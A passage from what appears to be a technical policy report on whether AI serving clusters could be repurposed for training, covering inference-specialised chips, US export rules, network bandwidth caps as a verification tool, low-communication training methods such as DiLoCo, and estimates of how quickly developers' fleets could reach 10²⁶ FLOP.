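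Groq's chips present a stronger physical obstacle to training. Most AI chips keep weights in separate high-bandwidth memory, but Groq's keep them in very fast memory on the processor itself, which holds only 230 megabytes per chip, according to the newsletter writer damnang2. A 671-billion-parameter model would need about 2,900 chips to serve at one byte per parameter and about 47,000 to train at the conventional 16 bytes, not counting memory for intermediate results. Training a frontier model this way would be extremely inefficient, although a much smaller model might fit.

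An assessor should judge these designs individually, because Cerebras also relies on on-chip memory and has trained language models on its chips as well as selling fast inference. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory, almost 200 times as much as Groq's. It can also work with an external memory system called MemoryX.

### Chips with the weights fixed in silicon

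Taalas, a start-up, builds the weights of one model into the chip. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and combines storage and computing in the same circuits. Turing Post calls the approach "model-as-silicon" and considers it suitable for stable, high-volume workloads. An operator cannot change the built-in weights after manufacture, so the chip cannot, strictly speaking, train that model.

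Chips with a model's weights fixed in hardware are the only kind for which a claim of "inference only" can rest on the chip alone. An assessor should still check whether the chip has any writable memory for added weights, since fine-tuning can train additions while the original weights stay fixed. The claim also covers only the chips. Ordinary processors or GPUs in the same building need their own assessment, and someone could still use text generated by the fixed model to train another model.

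The design is commercially risky because models change quickly and a buyer who wants a newer model needs new chips. Turing Post advises that companies running many fast-changing models will usually do better with GPUs, which suggests that fixed-weight chips will suit smaller, settled models before they suit frontier ones.

### Nvidia's H20 and the rule that shaped it

The H20, which Nvidia made for China, became known as an inference chip largely because of a US export rule. Earlier US limits had led Nvidia to slow the links between chips in its A800 and H800 models. By late 2023 it was clear that Chinese developers could train on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States then tightened the rule to require an export licence for chips above certain performance levels, regardless of how well they connected to other chips, according to Tom's Hardware's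 *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

The revised rule measures chips by total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area. According to arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), the lower tier of restrictions covered chips with a score between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

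The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the first limit. Its density of 2.9 is also below the other condition's threshold of 3.2. Nvidia reached these figures by cutting down the H100's silicon. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 78 active processing blocks, against 132 in the fastest H100.

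The two measures restricted neither memory nor links, and Nvidia kept both strong. The table gives figures for the server versions of the two chips and shows the memory calculation for each.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | about 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | about 3.4 TB/s |
| Links to other chips in the server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
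| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Minimum chips to serve a 671-billion-parameter model | 7 | 9 |
| Minimum chips to train it | 112 | 135 |

The H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) calculated from Nvidia's specifications. But the H20 reads its memory nearly a fifth faster. The H20 can perform 37 operations for each byte it reads, compared with about 290 for the H100, so it reaches its arithmetic limit with far fewer simultaneous requests. Below that limit, it can generate text faster than the H100. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) found that one of the new China-specific chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. A server of eight H20s can also hold the weights of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model,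 which an H100 server cannot.

The H20 can still train models. It has the same architecture as the H100 and runs the same software, and it takes fewer H20s than H100s to hold a model's training state. But matching the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. At 400 watts each, they would draw about 27 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s at their usual 700 watts each. The best evidence that Chinese developers can train well on chips made to satisfy export limits comes from the H800, which kept most of the H100's arithmetic throughput. The assessment of the H20 rests mainly on its specifications, which place it firmly among the chips that are inefficient for training.

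The US government extended its export controls to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year, according to Epoch AI. President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also arranged sales of the more powerful H200. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

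The H200 has the same processor design as the H100, so its arithmetic is not weak, and it has 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. By allowing H200 sales to China, the United States had given up trying to limit China to chips that were poor at training. Nvidia itself then decided to end the sales, as its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November 2026.

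The newest US rule, from the same week, covers remote access to chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip had been able to rent one abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, says remote access to powerful AI chips now counts as an export. Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips, and existing arrangements must be licensed or end by 17 February 2027. The summary dates the rule to 19 November, though Technopolis News reported new export rules on the 16th.

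SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. If they do, regulators could encounter more overseas clusters that tenants describe as inference-only. Where those clusters contain full Nvidia GPUs, regulators won't be able to confirm the description from the chips, because the same chips can train models.

### Whether the two jobs need different chips

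Companies that sell inference hardware often argue that training and inference need different chips. The chief executive of Rebellions, a South Korean maker of inference chips, made this argument to Athow and Hale (2026) in *'Those two jobs need different physics'*. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) attributes the two-thirds figure to Positron, which sells low-power inference servers with commodity memory. In a post that also promoted Jalapeño, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that training and high-volume inference place different demands on chips, software and networks.

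Other companies have an interest in the opposite view. Nvidia profits when customers buy one kind of GPU for everything, and Microsoft has told investors that it can repurpose its fleet. Google and Amazon sell access to both specialised and convertible chips, so they can benefit whichever view prevails.

Generation depends more on bandwidth and training more on arithmetic, so a designer who concentrates on one can lower its cost. This may mean that inference can run on a less powerful chip, but it does not mean that a chip good at inference cannot train. To rule out training, the designer must have given up something it requires, as Groq did with memory capacity and Taalas did with writable weights.

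Growth in inference capacity is not good evidence that chips are specialised for inference. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI) estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so general-purpose chips with faster memory and links would also raise it, and those chips can still train models.

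Convertible chips still make up most of the installed stock. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips accounted for more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and that Google's TPUs were the next largest group by chips shipped. Specialised chips could take a larger share of inference. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about a million AI research assistants in late 2027, mostly on specialised inference chips. Those assistants use 6% of the company's compute, so even this forecast does not imply that most of its hardware would be unable to train.

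Specialised chips could even add to training capacity, much as the Colossus 1 lease could, because each request that OpenAI moves to Jalapeño frees time on its Nvidia GPUs.

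## Whether the network allows training, and what a cap on it does

An operator whose chips can train may still argue that its network is too slow for a large training run. Thousands of chips training one model exchange data almost continuously, whereas separate copies of a finished model can serve users without exchanging any data with each other. Researchers have therefore proposed that a verifier cap the speed of the links between groups of chips, low enough to make a large training run impractical but high enough to let serving continue.

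### What crosses the network

To train faster, engineers run many replicas at once and give each one a different share of the batch. With k replicas, each computes a gradient from its own share, and the gradient for the whole batch is the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) ÷ k

Every replica updates its weights using this average, so all of them start the next step with identical weights. Without the exchange, the operator would end up with k different models, each trained on only a fraction of the data. The gradient has one number for every weight, so at every step each replica sends and receives about as much data as the model itself contains.

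Serving needs no such exchange between replicas, so only prompts and answers have to cross the network. Text is compact, since roughly two bytes can identify a token.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), from a project that Scher supervised, estimates the difference between training and serving for DeepSeek-R1. The gradient for the model's 671 billion weights takes 1.342 terabytes at two bytes per number. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed a training step of about 10 seconds. For serving, they assumed a 72-chip node that handles 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model.

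- training: 2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second
- serving: 72 × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

The factor of 2 in the first line covers sending and receiving. Rounded to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. The step time is only an order-of-magnitude guess, but even if a step took 100 seconds, training would still need almost 20,000 times as much traffic as serving.

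Scher and Thiergart had made a similar estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They put its gradient traffic at 131 gigabytes per second in each direction and the traffic for serving it from 128 chips at 85 kilobytes per second, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from serving speed, because the Llama figures imply only about 310 tokens per second per chip. Software that gets more tokens per second out of a chip narrows the gap between gradient and serving traffic, because it increases serving traffic without changing the size of the gradient.

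### When one copy of a model spans many nodes

Both estimates count traffic between replicas, but serving can also need a fast network within a replica. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, so an operator has to split it over two servers that exchange partial results. Between layers, the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, compared with two bytes for the token itself. At the 5,000 tokens per second that Scher and Thiergart cite for a 16-chip setup, sending these numbers from one server to the other once per token takes about 160 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second between the servers would cut throughput by more than 99%.

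Large mixture-of-experts models can need a fast network between nodes even for inference. Operators spread the experts over many nodes, so each token is sent to its experts and the results are sent back, repeatedly, as it passes through the layers. DeepSeek's units for generating text span 18 nodes, or 144 chips. A fast network between nodes is therefore weak evidence that an operator intends to train, because serving alone can justify it. An operator serving such a model also cannot easily claim that its nodes are too poorly connected to train together.

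A cap has to go around each replica, meaning all the nodes that hold one copy of the model, because a cap around each server would stop the operator from serving large models.

A boundary there leaves a fairly large group of chips inside it. DeepSeek's 144 chips exceed the minimum of 135 needed to train its 671-billion-parameter model conventionally. But even at peak 16-bit speed, 144 H100s would take about 16 months to complete the example run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

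The boundary of a replica can also be hard to define. DeepSeek reads prompts on one set of nodes and generates answers on another, so the KV cache has to move between them. The 6.7-gigabyte cache from the background section would take almost two hours to cross a link of 1 megabyte per second. Newer models can store much less per token, but even a cache a hundredth the size would take more than a minute, which is longer than users will wait for the first word. The operator would have to put both sets of nodes inside one boundary, making the group larger, or negotiate a higher cap. Disks that hold cached results outside the boundary raise the same problem.

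### How training can use less of the network

The case for a cap assumes that replicas exchange gradients at every step, but low-communication training methods don't require this. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

In DiLoCo, each group of chips starts from the same weights and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H, on its own share of the data. The chips inside a group still exchange gradients at every step. At the end of the round, each group subtracts its current weights from the weights it started with. The groups average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared starting weights, from which every group begins the next round. In the notation of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the average difference for M groups is:

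Δ = (1/M) × Σ (weights at the start of the round − weights of group m at its end)

The groups exchange one set of differences every H steps, so traffic between them falls by a factor of H. The original experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality, though on models far smaller than today's.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, reduces the load further by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times. This lowers peak traffic as well as average traffic, and the chips keep computing while the data travels. Engineers can also compress the differences by using fewer bits per number, or by sending only the largest changes and carrying the rest over to the next round.

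These savings reduce performance somewhat. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that training with eight groups instead of one reduces performance about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Its extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to reach the same result.

Nobody has measured the overhead of splitting a training run at frontier scale. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a simulator and finds that splitting adds little to the total compute unless there are many groups with limited memory and low bandwidth. An operator that links a few large datacentres avoids those conditions. A cap around every replica deliberately creates at least two of them, because it divides a cluster into many groups with little bandwidth between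 them.

### From a fixed set of chips to a cap on existing networks

Kulp and colleagues proposed the underlying mechanism, called "Fixed Set", in 2024. A manufacturer would build a small number of chips into a set, with fast links between them and no easy way to connect to chips outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this and a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them.

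Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips that operators already own. Each group would contain about 128 chips connected by normal fast links. Special network equipment would connect each group to the outside through a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 megabit per second for everyday serving and 400 gigabits per second for exceptional transfers. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the setting without access to the operator's code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart thought the mechanism could be ready in less than two years, which makes it one of the more practical options in their survey.

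Their calculation of the cap accounts for low-communication training. They start from Llama's 131 gigabytes per second, divide by 100 for less frequent exchanges and by another 100 for compression, and get 13.1 megabytes per second as the minimum for an efficient run. They want the cap to make training about 100 times slower, which gives roughly 130 kilobytes per second. The proposed cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second is still above the 85 kilobytes per second they calculated for serving.

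Even in 2024, the proposed cap was only slightly above the bandwidth that serving needed, and some systems now need more than it allows. The DeepSeek-R1 estimate for a busy 72-chip node is 1.4 megabytes per second, about 11 times the cap. Text compresses well, so an operator could close some of the gap by compressing traffic. Otherwise the verifier would have to raise the cap, which would then slow training less.

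Operators can also split training by layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Each group holds some of the model's layers and passes the numbers that represent each token to the next group, which can involve much less data than exchanging full gradients. Scher and Thiergart tested their cap on a hypothetical very deep model spread over 128 groups, with 5,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each:

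1,000,000 bits per second ÷ (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even if compression increased throughput a hundredfold, the run would process 1,250 tokens per second. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times as many, on a similar number of chips.

The cap is a switch and not part of the chip, so the operator can remove it. Scher and Thiergart count this partly as an advantage, since the parties could permit large training runs again if they later judged them safe. But a government that decided to leave an agreement could restore full speed just as easily.

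### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published an end-to-end test on real hardware. They used two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each node had two A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia chip. A small program on each node counted the bytes sent and received and recorded the totals every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

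The tests included two ordinary training jobs across both nodes, one of Llama 3.1 8B and one of a small mixture-of-experts model from the Mixtral family. For inference, Llama 2 70B produced text, Stable Diffusion XL produced images and Wan2.2 produced five-second videos. A third training job used DiLoCo to train Llama 3.1 8B again, exchanging weight differences only once every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
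|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | about 10 kB/s |

Video generation also stayed below 1 megabyte per second, with long gaps between bursts because each clip takes so much computing. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the limit at 1 megabyte per second. Once the models had loaded, this limit worked as an alarm threshold that separated all the training runs from all the inference workloads. Enforcing it as a hard cap would also prevent the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so sending it once at that speed would take nearly four and a half hours.

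DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the traffic, because each exchange produced a spike at least 150 times the limit. Since readings 15 seconds apart can miss short bursts, the researchers added a second alarm for any node that transferred more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A hard cap does not depend on the timing of the monitor's readings.

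This is good evidence that a simple byte counter can catch basic low-communication training on a small cluster, but much weaker evidence about commercial serving. The text model ran on a single node, so the 10 kilobytes per second was little more than prompts and answers. The experiment did not include a model whose experts span many nodes, and it did not account for KV caching. The researchers acknowledge that production systems often use dozens of chips across many nodes.

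The margin in the image result is also smaller than it first appears, because the 700-kilobyte peaks occurred at half a request per second. A larger group handling a few requests per second would probably exceed the limit through inference alone. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out image and video services altogether. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests reduce that concern, but the researchers recommend setting each limit by the number of requests and the size of the outputs.

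### Objections to a cap

Loading a model exceeds the cap, as the prototype confirmed. At Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either measuring traffic over a longer period or permitting rare bursts. They also describe a stricter procedure, in which the operator sends the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and the server checks them before passing them on. Loading only moves data inward, while training has to move it both ways, so an exception could lift the cap on inbound traffic and keep it on outbound traffic. These arrangements suit an operator that changes models every few weeks better than one that reassigns its nodes every night.

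A more serious problem with the prototype is that the operator could falsify its readings, because the monitor is software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" and unfit for production use. They defend it as a first step that an engineering team could install in a couple of person-weeks, mainly to build confidence within one country. A stronger version would use secure hardware to prove that the readings are genuine, or enforce the cap in separate equipment. Amodo, another group working on verification, built a limiter of this kind in 2026 with dedicated network processors attached to individual server trays.

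Whoever enforces the cap must also find every connection. The prototype monitored only the main Ethernet link and the connections inside each node, and a full system would have to cover all network cards and management networks. Some other channels may be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. They expect the security problems to be solvable, but neither they nor Sarbakysh and Moskvin have tested a cap against a skilled attacker.

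Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that a cap does not prevent small training runs inside each group. An operator could also tolerate the slow links and train for longer, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that a reasonable cap would slow a large run by a factor of about 100, turning a three-month run into one of 25 years. Their argument holds only if the slowdown remains that large as training methods improve.

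They also did not cover two common kinds of training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which replicas can do without exchanging gradients. Fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights produces a small gradient. If the added weights amounted to 1% of DeepSeek-R1, the gradient would shrink from 1.342 terabytes to about 13 gigabytes. The evidence for a cap therefore applies to training that updates all of a model's weights, which is mainly pre-training. A rule that covers every kind of training would need other checks too.

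A cap also reveals little about the work inside the boundary. For example, a verifier cannot use it to tell which model is being used for inference. Operators may prefer a cap to network taps that record content, because the verifier learns how much data crosses the boundary without reading any of it.

### How far low-communication training has come

Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will ever reduce gradient traffic to the level of text, but they expect verifiers to have to revise their caps. The largest published training runs over slow links give some idea of how soon they may need to. The table estimates compute with the 6N rule.

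| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The largest of these training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing roughly 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and smaller model, was about 82%.

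Most of the reduction in network traffic came from compression. From every block of 4,096 weight changes, the software sent only 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the full block at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional datacentre on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is not close to the frontier in quality.

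By the same figures, a cap of 1 megabyte per second would make such a run about 30 times slower, which is well short of a factor of 100. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes and would take 33 minutes to send. Collecting updates from 19 other participants, as this run did, would take more than 10 hours for every 20 minutes of computing. The slowdown would change with the number and size of the groups.

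Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used low-communication training between its own datacentres to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation of eight datacentres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. That is still about 105 megabytes per second, or 100 times the prototype's limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports roughly the same quality as ordinary training in direct comparisons on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

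*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model over slower links, of 100 and 200 megabits per second, and found a clear trade-off between keeping the chips busy and producing a good model. Even the slower link carries 12.5 megabytes per second. None of these experiments shows efficient pre-training of a large model at or below 1 megabyte per second.

A cluster with only an ordinary connection to other sites can probably still join a large training run. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit training over the internet any time soon. It calculates that the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, the gap would close in around five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle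 to assemble enough chips. A company that already owns several large datacentres does not have that problem.

Google also tested training with machines that are available only part of the time. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept four groups of chips training continuously and added up to 12 more at intervals, to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. With the largest additions, the run finished in 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality, while conventional training with the same additions took 80%. Another test combined two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. A serving cluster with little traffic at night could supply such capacity to a training run elsewhere, even if its chips are older and its link to the other site carries only a few gigabits per second.

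## How large a training run the cluster could complete

An operator with suitable chips and a fast enough network can train some model, but not necessarily a frontier one. An assessor can estimate the largest run a cluster could finish by multiplying four numbers:

training compute in FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and the chip's data sheet lists the peak. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into the 6N operations per token that training requires. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for other chips, and while the run recovers from failures.

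Consider 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

This cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 3 days and 10²⁶ in about 29. At this utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million H100-days, regardless of how many chips the operator uses.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B supports the 40% figure. Meta used 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and Scher and Thiergart put the run's speed at about 2.6 million tokens per second. By the 6N rule, that is 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 40% of the chips' combined peak. Meta's cluster was meant for training, so an operator converting a serving cluster might reach a lower percentage.

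### Using part of the cluster

If the operator trains for eight hours a night, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 88 days. Losing half an hour of each night to switching raises that to about 94 days. If the operator instead sets aside a tenth of the chips around the clock, the run takes about 290 days. Memory would be sufficient, because 10,000 H100s have about 75 times as much as conventional training of a 671-billion-parameter model needs.

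The formula leaves out a disadvantage of slow runs, which is that the frontier advances before they finish. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 during a 290-day run.

Small serving clusters are much further from the frontier. If each H800 counts as a full H100, the 2,224 that DeepSeek used at its daytime peak would need 3.6 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four months, or in two years using only the 18% of node-hours that DeepSeek's models did not use.

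### The size of current frontier runs

Estimates of training compute for recent frontier models mostly fall between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, and the example cluster would need 146 days to match it. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) still treated a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as a future possibility. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since taken nearly that much, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026).

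Anthropic appears to have reached the frontier with less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well the company's models predict text. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that release also states that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, including reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov takes this to cover most of the Claude models released in 2026 but perhaps not the largest, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

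A newer model does not always need more training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI believes this is because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

Estimates of training compute are also very uncertain. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from benchmark scores. This method overestimates compute if a developer has found a more efficient way to train.

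Given this uncertainty, a stated number of FLOP is a better test than "a frontier model", but the number will need regular review. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

### OpenAI's serving capacity

OpenAI is the easiest large developer to assess because it has disclosed the electrical power of the datacentres it uses. The total was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100s), with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

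The conversion from power to H100-equivalents depends on the mix of chips. Including its share of the server and supporting equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090 watts, but a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s. A fleet drawing 1.9 gigawatts would amount to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it contained only H100s and 2.3 million if only GB200s. Epoch AI infers the mix from Nvidia's sales, allowing for the delay between a sale and a working installation. As a check, it made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got a similar result, 1.64 million.

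According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. If the same split held at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users. At 40% utilisation, they could in theory perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 3.4 days, or between 2.7 and 4.7 days across Epoch AI's interval. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take 17 days, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 34.

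Similar splits for the other large developers are harder to find, but a tenth of each fleet is a useful comparison. The fleet sizes in the table are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Days for a tenth of the fleet to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 29 |
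| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 48 |

These fleets have grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that imply OpenAI's computing capacity will grow roughly fourfold during 2026. If that happens and half the capacity still goes to serving, that half will be able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 hours.

### Why 3.4 days is optimistic

OpenAI's serving chips are spread across more than one site. In September 2026, its only operating Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was still smaller than the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. A run on 870,000 H100-equivalents would therefore have to span several sites. With the chips split into eight groups, low-communication training would lengthen the run 1.5-fold, from 3.4 days to about 5.

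Some single sites are now large enough to make this unnecessary. Epoch AI's figures imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If that means 7% of the mid-2026 figure, Horinger could complete the same run in about five and a half weeks.

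Mixing chip generations can slow a cluster down, but apparently not enough to rule out a large training run. Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 of the faster Blackwell generation, for about 276,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, they would take 10.6 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would take 12.7 days if the Blackwells had to keep pace with the Hoppers, and 14.6 days if the operator used only the Hoppers. Getting the two generations to work together may also take engineers additional time.

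OpenAI's products have around a billion users, who would certainly notice if it moved all its serving chips to training. They might not notice a smaller diversion. If OpenAI's demand left 18% of capacity free, as DeepSeek's did, that free capacity would provide 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days and enough compute for a run the size of Grok 4's in about three months.

If a company raised its prices or switched to smaller models, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had moved chips to training or was responding to higher demand. Epoch AI expects both changes in an ordinary compute shortage, and thinks efficiency gains could keep everyday users from losing capability. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

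Epoch AI's definition of an H100-equivalent adds another error because it compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100. Hopper and Blackwell chips run 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed, so the figure of 989 trillion works for both. But according to Nesov, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. An H100-equivalent of Rubin chips would therefore deliver only about 450 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, and a 16-bit training run on them would take more than twice as long as the formula gives.

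The estimate can also be too pessimistic because it assumes 16-bit training. An operator that trained mostly in 8 bits, as DeepSeek does for its matrix multiplications, could approach twice the speed, and the half of OpenAI's compute used for serving could then finish the run in as little as 1.7 days. The 3.4-day figure is therefore a minimum only for 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

### Utilisation and the network

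*Utilisation* differs between clusters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes keeping it high as a continuing effort for engineers, because faster chips and more complex ways of dividing the work both tend to lower it. The table shows the effect of utilisation on the 100,000-H100 cluster, together with some network losses from the previous section.

| Conditions | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
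|---|---|
| 50% utilisation | 23 days |
| 40% utilisation | 29 days |
| 30% utilisation | 39 days |
| 20% utilisation | 59 days |
| 40%, with pauses like Covenant-72B's (computing 94.5% of the time) | 31 days |
| 40%, with pauses like INTELLECT-1's (computing 82% of the time) | 36 days |
| 40%, with a cap that slows training 100-fold | 8 years |

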